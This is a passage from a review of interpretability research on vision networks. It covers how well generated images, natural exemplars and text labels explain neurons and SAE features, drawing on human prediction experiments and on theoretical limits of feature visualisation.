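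These tests used the digital twins, and no monkey saw the generated images. Gemini, Imagen and the V4 twin also learned from overlapping kinds of photographs, and all the test photographs came from ImageNet. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions might work less well on other kinds of images.

### What survives when neurons become sentences

Lad and colleagues also asked whether neurons with similar responses receive similar descriptions. They represented each neuron by its most activating photographs and calculated the similarity of every pair of neurons from the activity these photographs evoke. They repeated the calculation with other representations of the same neurons and correlated each new set of similarities with the first. A correlation of 1 would mean that both representations rank the pairs of neurons in the same order of similarity.

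| Representation of the neuron | Correlation with activity, V4 | Correlation with activity, V1 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 embeddings of the photographs | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Text embeddings of the captions | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Text embeddings of the description | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| DINOv3 embeddings of images made from the description | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The photographs preserve the relations between neurons better than the text does, which supports the case for images. However, images generated from the descriptions also preserve them better than the descriptions themselves. Imagen received only the description, so it can't have restored information about the neuron that the description had lost. More likely, the description still contained the information, but the text embedding didn't represent it usefully. Two descriptions can use different words for shapes that look almost the same, and drawing both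 would make the similarity obvious. Researchers who want to compare labels across thousands of units might therefore get better results by generating images from the labels and comparing those.

Words were still useful for explaining the result. Lad and colleagues arranged the V4 neurons on a map by similarity of activity and added nouns and adjectives from their descriptions. Neighbouring neurons tended to have similar words, which changed gradually across the map from eyes and round organic shapes to geometric textures and repeated patterns. Without the words, readers could have seen groups of neurons on the map but not what those groups were.

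### Do generated pairs lead to better labels?

Labelling generated images could combine the strengths of both methods, using the images to isolate a property and the labels to describe it. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, tested this on 512 SAE features from synthetic faces, along with features from images of tumour tissue and from satellite images. For each feature, they took a real image's embedding, moved it along the feature's direction to a high and a low activation, and decoded both versions with a diffusion model. Ideally, the two images differ only in the feature. They then asked a vision-language model to name what was present in the high-activation images and missing from the low-activation ones.

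They score a label by asking GPT-4.1 whether the concept is present in each of up to 200 new images, half of which activate the feature. Precision P is the share of images GPT-4.1 accepts that do activate the feature, and recall R is the share of activating images that it accepts. Their Semantic Label Quality score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The table gives average scores for labels based on different comparison images. The score uses images from the original dataset, whereas CoSy tests labels on generated images. Guessing gives about 50%. GPT-4.1 and the smaller, openly available Qwen3-VL wrote labels for the faces.

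| Comparison images | Faces (GPT-4.1) | Faces (Qwen3-VL) | Tissue (GPT-4.1) | Satellite (GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random real images | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Closest real images | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Generated pairs | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Generated pairs improved the labels only for faces, and only when GPT-4.1 wrote the labels. The gain over random real images was 1.3 points. Meissen and colleagues estimate that differences above 0.6 points are significant for faces, but this accounts only for variation from the random choice of test images. For tissue and satellite images, the generated pairs gave worse labels than activating images alone.

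They attribute the difference to the kind of concept. Someone can remove glasses or a hat from a face and leave everything else alone, but it is unclear what a satellite image of open water should show once the water is gone. This explanation is plausible, and the decoder's accuracy doesn't better explain why the generated satellite images were less helpful. The decoder was more faithful for satellite images, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 to the original embeddings after a round trip, compared with 0.75 for faces.

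This experiment comes closer than RecSAEI's to testing generated images on their own, because both images in each pair come from the decoder. RecSAEI shows its reconstructions alongside real photographs, and the photographs can correct a misleading impression. This may partly explain why RecSAEI's interventions usually helped a little, while the generated pairs often did harm.

The real images closest to an edited embedding also gave poor results, and Meissen and colleagues conclude that real images which differ only in the chosen concept are rare. Bouanani and colleagues had more success, but they looked for images close to an activating photograph rather than to an edited embedding.

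Scores differ widely between features, which the average does not show. Among the face features, 54 scored above 75% only with generated pairs, 60 only with random real images, and 116 with both. For 281, neither method reached 75%. Choosing the better label for each feature would raise the average to 72.1%. Part of that rise is luck, because the higher of two noisy scores is usually too high, but the two methods seem to suit different features.

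The choice of activating images mattered too. For tissue, labels based on the most extreme images scored 63.6%, compared with 69.9% for labels based on images from a wider range of activations. Meissen and colleagues mention that a feature for pale staining may be most active on empty slides, which are pale but contain no tissue.

A high score still doesn't prove that a label is correct. Suppose a feature detects striped fur with an F1 score of φ, a share c of images with striped fur also show tall grass, and the same share of images with tall grass also show striped fur. Under simplifying assumptions, the wrong label "tall grass" receives a score of about c · φ. With φ = 0.95 and c = 0.9, this is 85.5%, well above every average in the table. Meissen and colleagues found something similar when they labelled directions for 14 known properties of faces. One label for "red lipstick" was "Dark/Black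 Lipstick", and one for "dark hair" was about hair without a head covering. Yet the generated labels scored 85.2% on average, close to the 88.2% for the correct names.

### Translating a visualisation into words

Generated images can also lead to words without a model that looks at them and writes a description. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, propose TEXTER, which explains a classifier's decision about one photograph. It first estimates how much each neuron in a layer contributed to the decision. Starting with all the layer's activations at zero, it raises them in 100 steps to their actual values and calculates

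sⱼ = zⱼ × (average slope of the category score with respect to zⱼ),

where zⱼ is the activation of neuron j. TEXTER takes the six neurons with the highest contributions and uses MACO to generate an image that makes the sum of their activations as high as possible. The image therefore doesn't belong to any one neuron. Since only the sum counts, it may also activate a few of the six very strongly and the others hardly at all.

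To describe the image in words, TEXTER feeds it back to the classifier, converts the classifier's activations into a CLIP embedding, and picks the three closest descriptions from a list. The conversion uses a linear map that Yamauchi and colleagues trained on photographs. This bypasses CLIP's own image encoder, which is probably an advantage, because CLIP rarely recognised MACO images in tests by Görgün and colleagues. However, the linear map may be inaccurate for an image that looks nothing like a photograph.

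For a photograph of a cat, converting the photograph's own activations gives "cushions", and TEXTER gives "whisker spots". Both answers come from a list that normally contains 130 short descriptions, 100 from a language model given only the predicted category and 30 from a vision-language model also given the photograph. If a classifier recognised cartons by Chinese text, as in the example from Bykov and colleagues, TEXTER could report this only if one of these models had listed it.

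The images usually preserve the classifier's decision. With ordinary neurons, ResNet-50 assigned 92% of the images to the category it had predicted for the original photograph, but a vision transformer did so for only 11%. When Yamauchi and colleagues used SAE features instead of neurons, the transformer's share rose to 99%. For the transformer, then, the choice of unit largely determined whether the images preserved its decision.

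The main evaluation of the descriptions is partly circular because it measures how well they match TEXTER's own generated images, which TEXTER used to produce its descriptions. On this measure, TEXTER did better than the direct conversion on all five classifiers. When Yamauchi and colleagues instead compared the descriptions with the original photographs, which the direct conversion had used, the direct conversion did better on all five.

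They also ran a test that depends less on the choice of images. A separate network finds the regions of a photograph that match a description, and the test starts with a blank image and reveals those regions first. The sooner the category score rises, the more the described regions matter to the classifier. On 100 photographs, TEXTER had the best average score for every classifier. For ResNet-50, it scored 0.490, compared with 0.481 for the direct conversion and 0.482 for descriptions picked at random. The lead was larger for a version of ResNet-50 trained without category labels, where TEXTER scored 0.549, the direct conversion 0.498 and the random descriptions 0.508.

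These results suggest that TEXTER's words refer to more important parts of the photograph, but they don't show that the words name the right property. Yamauchi and colleagues point out that "cat body" and "striped pattern" cover nearly the same region, so the test would give them similar scores whichever one the classifier uses.

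## Do generated images help people predict a unit's response?

In Gu and colleagues' prediction test, a language model looked at the images. Researchers usually make prototypical images for people, who may notice different things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation to people as

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

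Accuracy without an image is subtracted because people can often guess a unit's response without any explanation. If they are right in 60% of cases without an image and 67% with one, the image raises accuracy by 7 percentage points. The correct answers come from the network, so nobody has to decide in advance what the unit responds to.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test on channels in GoogLeNet, measuring a channel's response as its mean activation over all positions. For each channel, participants saw reference images, usually nine that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly, and then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly.

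The reference images were either natural exemplars or "synthetic" images made with Olah and colleagues' activation maximisation method. Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best performance people could reach, so they took the two new photographs from opposite extremes. One was among the 20 least activating of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and the other ranked between 91st and 110th from the top.

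The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with this kind of network, and covered 45 channels. The second had 23 participants, ten of them experts, covered 80 channels, and also varied the number of reference images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, plus or minus two standard errors.

| Experiment | Reference images | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | nine strong, nine weak | 82 ± 4 | 92 ± 2 |
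| Second | nine strong, nine weak | 72 ± 4 | 91 ± 3 |
| Second | one strong | 64 ± 5 | 73 ± 4 |

Participants in the first experiment scored close to the 50% expected from guessing when they had no reference images. The synthetic images clearly helped, which is evidence that they don't show only artefacts of the search. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, an accuracy of A would mean that they knew the answer in a fraction 2A − 1 of trials. In the first experiment, they would have known it in 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with natural exemplars. Participants were also more confident with natural exemplars and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

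Expertise made no significant difference, so it probably doesn't explain why synthetic images did worse in the second experiment, though the use of different channels may. Selecting channels that looked easy to interpret seems to have had little effect. Participants in the first experiment did only slightly better on nine channels picked this way than on randomly chosen ones.

Adding weakly activating images tended to improve accuracy, much as the bottom images did in Gu and colleagues' test. Three participants said these images were important in their decisions.

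### Why did natural exemplars do better?

Natural exemplars resemble the test photographs. If the exemplars for the striped-fur channel all show tigers in tall grass, the photograph ranked 100th probably does too, and a participant can choose it by matching the animal or even the grass. A participant shown a synthetic image of orange and black bands would have to recognise the pattern on a real tiger.

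Borowski and colleagues consider whether this gives natural exemplars an unfair advantage, and reply that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is a good reason to use photographs in the test, but someone who has misunderstood the channel could still answer correctly by matching grass to grass.

Some synthetic images were also hard to interpret, and a few participants found them exhausting. The difficult channels tended to have varied reference images or features that matched no familiar concept. Participants also rated how intuitively the synthetic images explained a channel's natural exemplars, on a scale from −100 to 100. Their ratings were neutral on average but varied widely.

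### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

If synthetic images isolate what raises a unit's activation, they should help people predict how changing a photograph affects that unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this on 18 GoogLeNet channels in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

The experimenters took photographs that strongly activate a channel and made two copies of each, covering a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each copy with a plain colour. They placed the square where it gave the lowest activation in one copy and the highest in the other. Participants chose the copy they expected to activate the channel more. For the striped-fur channel, one copy might hide a tiger's flank and the other a piece of sky.

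Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions, with 18 main trials per person. The two first authors also did the task in every condition, as experts. The conditions included synthetic images, natural exemplars, a mixture of the two, and photographs blurred everywhere except in the region that matters most to the channel. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Experts |
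|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4 | 69 ± 5 |
| Natural | 67 ± 3 | 73 ± 3 |
| Mixed | 67 ± 3 | 68 ± 4 |
| Blurred | 66 ± 3 | 70 ± 4 |
| None | 60 ± 3 | 62 ± 3 |

Synthetic images and natural exemplars each raised crowd workers' accuracy by 7 percentage points over seeing no reference images. Only the condition without reference images differed significantly from the others. Simple rules that use no reference images did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object more visible would be right 63% of the time, and so would always choosing the copy whose square covers the less varied pixels.

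In the earlier task, where participants saw nine strong and nine weak images, natural exemplars led by 10 to 19 points, but they gave crowd workers no such advantage in this one. This fits the suspicion that people were matching scenes in the earlier task. Here both copies come from the same photograph, so recognising tall grass doesn't help people choose between them.

People also seem to differ in how they interpret synthetic images. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement between participants with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.14 among participants who saw synthetic images and 0.33 among those who saw natural exemplars.

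The experiment doesn't support the claim that synthetic images convey causes better than photographs do, but it may be too coarse to detect a small advantage. A square that hides a tiger's stripes also hides much of the tiger, so someone who thinks the channel detects tigers will often give the same answer as someone who thinks it detects stripes. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a square of fixed size can't cover the relevant part precisely. An image-editing model, like the one Zaigrajew and colleagues used to test labels, might remove only the stripes.

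### The same task with newer images

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) repeated the occlusion task with images from MACO, the method they introduce in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They analysed answers from 174 people about three classifiers: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. The units were the outputs for 19 categories, such as "peacock" and "broccoli".

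In a pilot, people who saw no reference images were right 83% of the time, because one of the two squares often covered only background. Fel and colleagues therefore moved that square onto another object or a different part of the same object.

The results are differences in log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability of a correct answer. MACO images raised the log-odds by 0.92 compared with no images, or by 0.69 when a mask faded the parts of the image that had mattered least during the search. If people were right 60% of the time without images, these gains would raise their accuracy to 79% and 75%. MACO images also helped significantly more than images from Olah and colleagues' method, which were not significantly better than no images.

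So the way an image is made affects how much people learn from it, and we can't generalise the 2021 result to every kind of generated image. But Fel and colleagues didn't test natural exemplars, so their experiment doesn't show whether MACO images would do better than photographs. Output units are also a favourable case, because someone who recognises broccoli in the picture knows which object to look for. The word "broccoli" would probably have helped just as much.

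### Are larger networks easier to interpret?

Units might be easier to interpret in networks that are larger or trained on more data. A larger network has more units, so it may need fewer polysemantic ones. Networks trained on more data also tend to make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on the same features. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) by again asking people which of two photographs activates a unit more strongly.

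The study compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Most were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, but two were first trained on 400 million images. For each network, the researchers picked 84 units at random and collected 30 answers per unit. More than 1,900 crowd workers took part, and 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks.

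Scale did not improve people's predictions. With natural exemplars, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison. Networks that classify more accurately, or whose decisions are more like people's, were no easier to interpret.

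Zimmermann and colleagues tested synthetic images and natural exemplars on seven networks, and the synthetic images helped people less on all seven. Weak activation can't explain this, because they adjusted the search so that the synthetic images activated each unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. They left out the two vision transformers because they knew of no sound way to generate images for them.

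A version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input was a partial exception. People predicted its units' responses from synthetic images considerably better than they did for the standard ResNet-50, though natural exemplars still helped them more. The way a network is trained can evidently make it easier to visualise, even if making it larger does not.

For almost every network, people shown natural exemplars were right more often when they felt confident. With synthetic images, this was true for two networks at most. People who misread a synthetic image may therefore not realize they have done so.

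The result applies to networks of moderate size. The largest vision model of the time had 22 billion weights, but Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't test it because those weights were not public. They also tested individual units, assuming that each represents a feature. If larger networks spread a feature over many units, single channels could stay just as hard to interpret while SAE features became easier to interpret.

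### Ordinary photographs

In these tests, the correct answer was nearly always an extreme photograph. Even the photograph ranked 110th of 50,000 is in the top 0.22%. Zimmermann and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeating the 2023 experiment on two versions of ResNet-50 with less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations. They kept the same reference images.

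Accuracy with natural exemplars dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the others do. Accuracy with synthetic images, which were tested at only one of the harder levels, fell almost to chance. In the units that were checked, activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak for extreme photographs, so the harder photographs probably don't belong to a different kind of behaviour. People had learned to recognise what activates a unit most, but not to predict how it responds to the rest of the dataset. For the striped-fur channel, they might recognise that tigers activate it strongly but fail to predict its response to a tabby cat.

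### Images from diffusion models and learned inverses

All four experiments used images made by activation maximisation without a learned generator, and none included images from a learned inverse. The data for the most recent occlusion study date from September 2023, and the experiments predate the diffusion-based methods and decoders that researchers now use for single units, so their results apply to an older kind of image. None of the four gave participants a concept label, so they can't show whether people predict better from images or from words.

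No study seems to have repeated either task with human participants using images from a diffusion model or a learned inverse, although a brief search could have missed one. Participants in Görgün and colleagues' study of VITAL did not predict activations, and Gu and colleagues' test had no human participants. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) recounts the MACO experiment and suggests repeating it with meaningful directions instead of single neurons. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises SAE features inside a diffusion model, relies on visual judgement because researchers have no accepted measure of how well people can interpret such images.

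The outcome of such a study is hard to predict. Images from a diffusion model look like photographs, so people might find them as easy to use as natural exemplars. But if the generator put tall grass behind every tiger, people could do better in the two-photograph task by matching the grass, since the strongly activating photograph would often contain it too, even though grass doesn't affect the unit's response. The occlusion task would be less prone to this problem. A fair comparison would need both tasks, natural exemplars, and a group that sees no images.

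Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would require more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. But a sample of units would be enough to compare kinds of images. Testing 84 units would require 63 people for each kind of image. At the 2023 rate of $2.79 per participant, that would cost about $176 per kind, before fees and payments to people who fail the quality checks. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes a version of the task that a computer can run without participants.

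## When does a generated image misrepresent a unit?

People in the prediction experiments learned less from synthetic images than from photographs. They may have misread the synthetic images, but those images may also have activated the units in a way that photographs don't.

### Do networks process visualisations like photographs?

A generated image can activate a unit strongly through earlier activations that are quite different from those a photograph would produce. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested for this in GoogLeNet with Olah and colleagues' activation maximisation method. They chose output units because the class each one should respond to is known. If an image generated for a cat output explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats do, such as units for paws.

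For every layer, they measured how similar the activations of two images were with Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if both images put the layer's activations in the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They averaged it over pairs of photographs from the same category (r_same), pairs from different categories (r_diff), and pairs of a visualisation and a photograph from its category (r_vis). The score for a layer is

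s = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

A visualisation scores 1 if it resembles photographs of its category as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them only as much as photographs of unrelated things do. With correlations of 0.34 for r_vis, 0.5 for r_same and 0.3 for r_diff, the score would be 0.04/0.2 = 0.2.

Comparing every pair of photographs in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years, so Geirhos and colleagues picked ten categories at random, made ten visualisations for each, and compared a sample of the pairs. The score stayed close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

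Visualisations look unlike anything in the training set, which might explain the low scores. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues calculated new baselines from two other collections of photographs, one with new pictures of the ImageNet categories and another, NINCO, with only objects outside those categories. Except in the last few layers, same-category photographs from either collection still resembled each other much more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs. The kind of unfamiliarity found in these photographs is therefore not enough to explain the low scores, although visualisations may be even further from the training photographs than NINCO is.

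Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images. There is good evidence that the two kinds of image take different routes to the output, but the correlation may exaggerate the difference. It compares activations position by position, and photographers tend to put the main object in the middle, while activation maximisation often repeats a pattern across the whole image. The same channels could therefore be active for both, but in different places. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would help to show whether the channels differ or only the positions. The experiment also covers only the output units of one network.

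The comparison is a sanity check for any method that generates images. A low score is evidence against the method, but a high score doesn't prove that its images are right. Natural exemplars pass automatically because they are photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at real images as well. They also show that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations almost arbitrarily while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images.

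### What the extremes of a function leave open

Better optimisation wouldn't remove a more basic limit, which Geirhos and colleagues prove mathematically. Suppose that a visualisation method works perfectly. For a unit with activation f(x), it finds the image with the lowest possible activation, the image with the highest, and the two activations, f_min and f_max. A decoder is any rule that turns these four pieces of information into a guess g(x) about the activation for every other image. It could be a formula or a person looking at the pictures. Its error is the largest mistake it makes on any image:

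error = max over x of |f(x) − g(x)|.

A decoder that ignores the pictures and always guesses the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, is never wrong by more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. Under the theorem, no decoder can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit f and every decoder, another unit f′ of the same kind has exactly the same visualisation, and the decoder's error on f′ is at least half the range.

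"Of the same kind" covers several possible assumptions about the unit. The theorem holds if f can be any function with values between 0 and 1, if a neural network computes it, or if that network has minimised its average error on some dataset. It also holds for piecewise linear functions and for functions that only rise or only fall.

A case with a single input shows why. Let x measure how pronounced the stripes in an image are, from 0 for plain fur to 1 for the boldest tiger. Two units respond as follows:

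| Stripes, x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second unit | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For both units, a visualisation can show plain fur for the lowest activation and the boldest tiger for the highest. At x = 0.5, perhaps a tabby cat, the first unit is inactive and the second is fully active. Any guess at the tabby's activation from these two pictures will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units.

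The same example illustrates a second theorem, that nobody can be sure even whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, because the tabby is at the minimum for one unit and at the maximum for the other.

Stronger assumptions about the function help only a little. Even if it is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, no guaranteed error bound can be smaller than a quarter of its range. Knowing how fast the activation can change helps only if it changes slowly. If the function has a single input and is known to be a straight line, the visualisation reveals all of it, because two points determine a line. With two inputs, two points are not enough. The functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ are both 0 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0.

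The theorems concern the worst image and the worst unit, so a decoder may do much better in ordinary use. For the two units in the table, guessing g(x) = x gives an average error of 0.25 over all values of x, while always guessing 0.5 gives 0.375. People in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues did better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues point out that this is consistent with the theorems, because people's guesses may suit the units that training tends to produce. It is not known how often training produces pairs like the two striped-fur units.

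There is some preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 GoogLeNet units with existing human results, Geirhos and colleagues measured how sharply the search for a visualisation turned between its first steps. People had tended to be worse at predicting a unit's response when the turn was sharper (a rank correlation of −0.36). However, the straightness of the whole search path had almost no correlation with people's performance (0.02).

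### Does the objection apply to learned inverses?

Geirhos and colleagues tested images produced by a search over pixels. A learned inverse is trained on photographs paired with their activations, and it can generate images for activations below a unit's maximum. The theorems assume that only the extremes are known, so they don't directly cover images generated at several activations. In the table, an image made for an activation of 0.5 would have bold stripes (0.75) for the first unit and faint ones (0.25) for the second, which would distinguish the two units. Generating images at several activations therefore answers this objection better than making a single image more realistic. But any finite set of images leaves gaps between the activations it covers, and Geirhos and colleagues note that their argument extends to sets of top exemplars.

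An inverse's images look more natural, but researchers still have to measure whether the network processes them as it processes photographs. FeatInv's images from pooled features also looked more natural, yet their activations had little to do with the targets. The layer comparison would be more precise for an inverse than for activation maximisation, because a researcher could compare each reconstruction with its own original in every layer instead of relying on category averages.

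*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) compares paintings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington with paintings from 19 image generators. The two groups largely separate along the two directions in which their CLIP embeddings vary most, although calculating these directions required no information about who or what made each painting. This separation is a reason for caution when using a generated image to represent a unit.

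The separation remained after the images were converted to greyscale and shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, but mostly disappeared at 24 by 24. Asperti also trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of cropped paintings. It was right 94.3% of the time with crops 40% as wide as the shorter side, but only 51.6% of the time, close to chance, with 10% crops. The cause is therefore unlikely to be fine texture or a defect in one corner. Saving every image again in the same file format also made no difference, but this would not remove traces of earlier compression from the pixels. Statistics of texture at several scales predicted about 60% of the variation along the two directions. Differences in the paintings' subjects may also contribute.

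Asperti then changed generated paintings to move their embeddings along the main direction. No pixel value changed by more than 5% of its full range, and people could hardly see the changes. Four of the embeddings moved by 0.21 to 0.47, in a plane where the paintings' coordinates are of similar size. In a later experiment, the average movement along the first direction was only 0.079. Even so, two images that look nearly the same to people can have noticeably different embeddings.

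None of this shows that generated images misrepresent any particular unit. Asperti studied paintings, not photographs, and whole embeddings, not neurons or SAE features. The directions also belong to this collection of paintings and may not matter elsewhere in CLIP. Suppose that generated images differ from human-made ones by an average shift δ in the embedding, and that a unit adds up the embedding's values with weights d. Its activation then changes on average by

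d · δ = ‖d‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between d and δ. If d has length 1, δ has length 0.3 and cos θ is 0.1, the change is 0.03. If the two are perpendicular, the average doesn't change at all. To find out which case applies, a researcher has to measure the unit's activation on photographs and on their reconstructions.

The separation could also affect CoSy's tests of concept labels, because they use photographs as control images. Almost any label would score well for a unit that responds to some general property of generated images. Random category names scored no better than chance for output units, so the effect was probably small there. For a hidden unit, images generated from unrelated words would be a better control than photographs.

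### One image for several patterns

Some images mislead even though the network processes them normally. Suppose a unit activates at 10 for striped fur and at 8 for the bars of a car's radiator grille. A search for the highest activation will return striped fur every time, even if 70 of the 100 photographs that activate the unit above 5 show cars. The image correctly shows what activates the unit most, but someone who relied on it would misunderstand most of the unit's strong responses.

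One response to this problem is to interpret directions in a layer's activations instead of single neurons. A direction combines several neurons and may separate patterns that individual neurons mix. Suppose that tigers give two neurons activations of 5 and 4, while car grilles give them 5 and 0. The first neuron responds equally to both, but a direction that adds 0.6 times the first activation to 0.8 times the second gives 6.2 for tigers and 3 for grilles. SAE features are directions of this kind.

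Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared neurons with learned directions in three experiments with human participants. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations A, with one row per image, as

A ≈ Z Dᵀ,

where no entry of Z or D may be negative. Each column of D is a direction, and Z lists how much of each direction every image contains. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 photographs that activate it most and learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on them. They then chose the direction that was most often the strongest across these photographs.

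Participants did Borowski and colleagues' two-photograph task, using nine strongly activating photographs and nine contrasting ones as references. Each experiment covered 80 neurons and their matching directions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Experiment | Network | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ResNet50 | 78.8 ± 1.5 | 83.5 ± 1.4 |
| Second | ResNet50 | 76.2 ± 1.6 | 85.1 ± 1.4 |
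| Third | VGG16 | 77.1 ± 1.6 | 81.5 ± 1.5 |

The second and third experiments tried to correct a flaw in the first that also affects earlier studies with this task. If all the contrasting photographs show monkeys, a participant can reject the new photograph of a monkey without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin and colleagues therefore looked for contrasting photographs from the same categories as the strong ones, or from broader categories where necessary, but they report that this only partly corrected the flaw. For ResNet50, the learned directions' lead over neurons grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points. Allowing for guesses, participants knew the answer in about 70% of trials with directions and 52% with neurons.

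The directions also became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while the neurons showed no significant trend. This matters for prototypical images, since researchers often want to visualise deep units. By a measure based on the slope of the category score, the directions affected the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did, so the clearer patterns weren't irrelevant to those decisions.

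Colin and colleagues also measured how far each direction spreads over the p neurons of its layer:

H = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's entries and ‖d‖₂ its length. H is 1 for a direction along a single neuron and 0 for one that uses all neurons equally. With four neurons, a direction that uses two of them equally has H = 0.59. The averages were 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so ResNet50's directions are more spread out. People found ResNet50 easier to interpret than VGG16 when they saw directions, but not when they saw neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that larger networks are no easier to interpret may therefore depend partly on their choice of neurons.

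All the reference images were photographs, so the experiments don't show whether generated images of directions are clearer than generated images of neurons. Zhou and colleagues' ratings suggest that images of directions are clearer, at least for SAE features. But a single direction doesn't fully describe the original neuron. In the example above, an image of the tiger direction would be easy to understand but would omit the car grilles that also activate the first neuron.

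Earlier automated evidence supports the same conclusion, but this kind of comparison can easily mislead. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* finds directions by clustering images with similar activations. It scores each neuron or direction by how similar its five most activating images are, according to a separate image network. In an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on small photographs, cluster directions scored higher than neurons. The same gap appeared in untrained networks. Clustering groups similar images by design, so a set of similar images is not enough to show that a network has learned the feature they share.

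### Strong responses and accompanying content

A unit that responds to a single pattern can behave differently at moderate activations. Zhou and colleagues' "tennis ball" feature, for example, was moderately active for courts without a ball. The automated study tested how well images at one level of activation predict others at the same level. These predictions became less accurate as the activations became less extreme, for both neurons and cluster directions, whether the study compared images by colour, general appearance or category. A researcher who wants to describe a unit's whole range of activations therefore needs more evidence for moderate activations than for the highest ones.

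An image can also misrepresent a unit by including something that merely accompanies what the unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass would pass their sanity check, because the network processes it like the photographs it was trained on, but a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows.

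### A procedure for checking an image

Five checks catch most of these errors between them. They are listed from the cheapest to the most informative.

| Check | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip activation | The image doesn't activate the unit | The image is adversarial or contains irrelevant things |
| Several seeds | Content comes from one random start | The generator adds the same content every time |
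| Second generator | Content comes from the first generator | Both generators add the same content |
| Moderate activations | The strongest response is unlike the usual one | The generators can't produce a relevant pattern |
| Held-out photographs | The image omits a pattern or shows a mere accompaniment | The pattern is missing from the photographs too |

For the round-trip check, a researcher compares the unit's activation on the finished image with its activations on photographs. An activation of 8 is hard to interpret by itself, but it is clearly high if only 1% of photographs exceed it. An activation far above that of every photograph is a warning sign, because the unit may be responding to something that photographs never contain.

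An image can activate a unit strongly and still be adversarial, meaning that it exploits the network's weights without showing anything relevant. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a search makes a few scattered changes to a white canvas until an image encoder gives the result a high similarity to a target. To people, the image looks nothing like the target. Gradually blending it into a real photograph of the target often makes the similarity drop sharply before it recovers, so the two images seem to reach the same score in different ways.

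Geirhos and colleagues' layer comparison can help detect images that misrepresent a unit, since their activations in earlier layers should differ from those of photographs. Blending could also serve as a test, but a drop in activation is informative only if it is larger than the drop seen when blending two ordinary photographs. FeatInv had the most trouble with equal mixtures of two photographs' feature maps, so a mixture can be unusual even when both photographs are natural.

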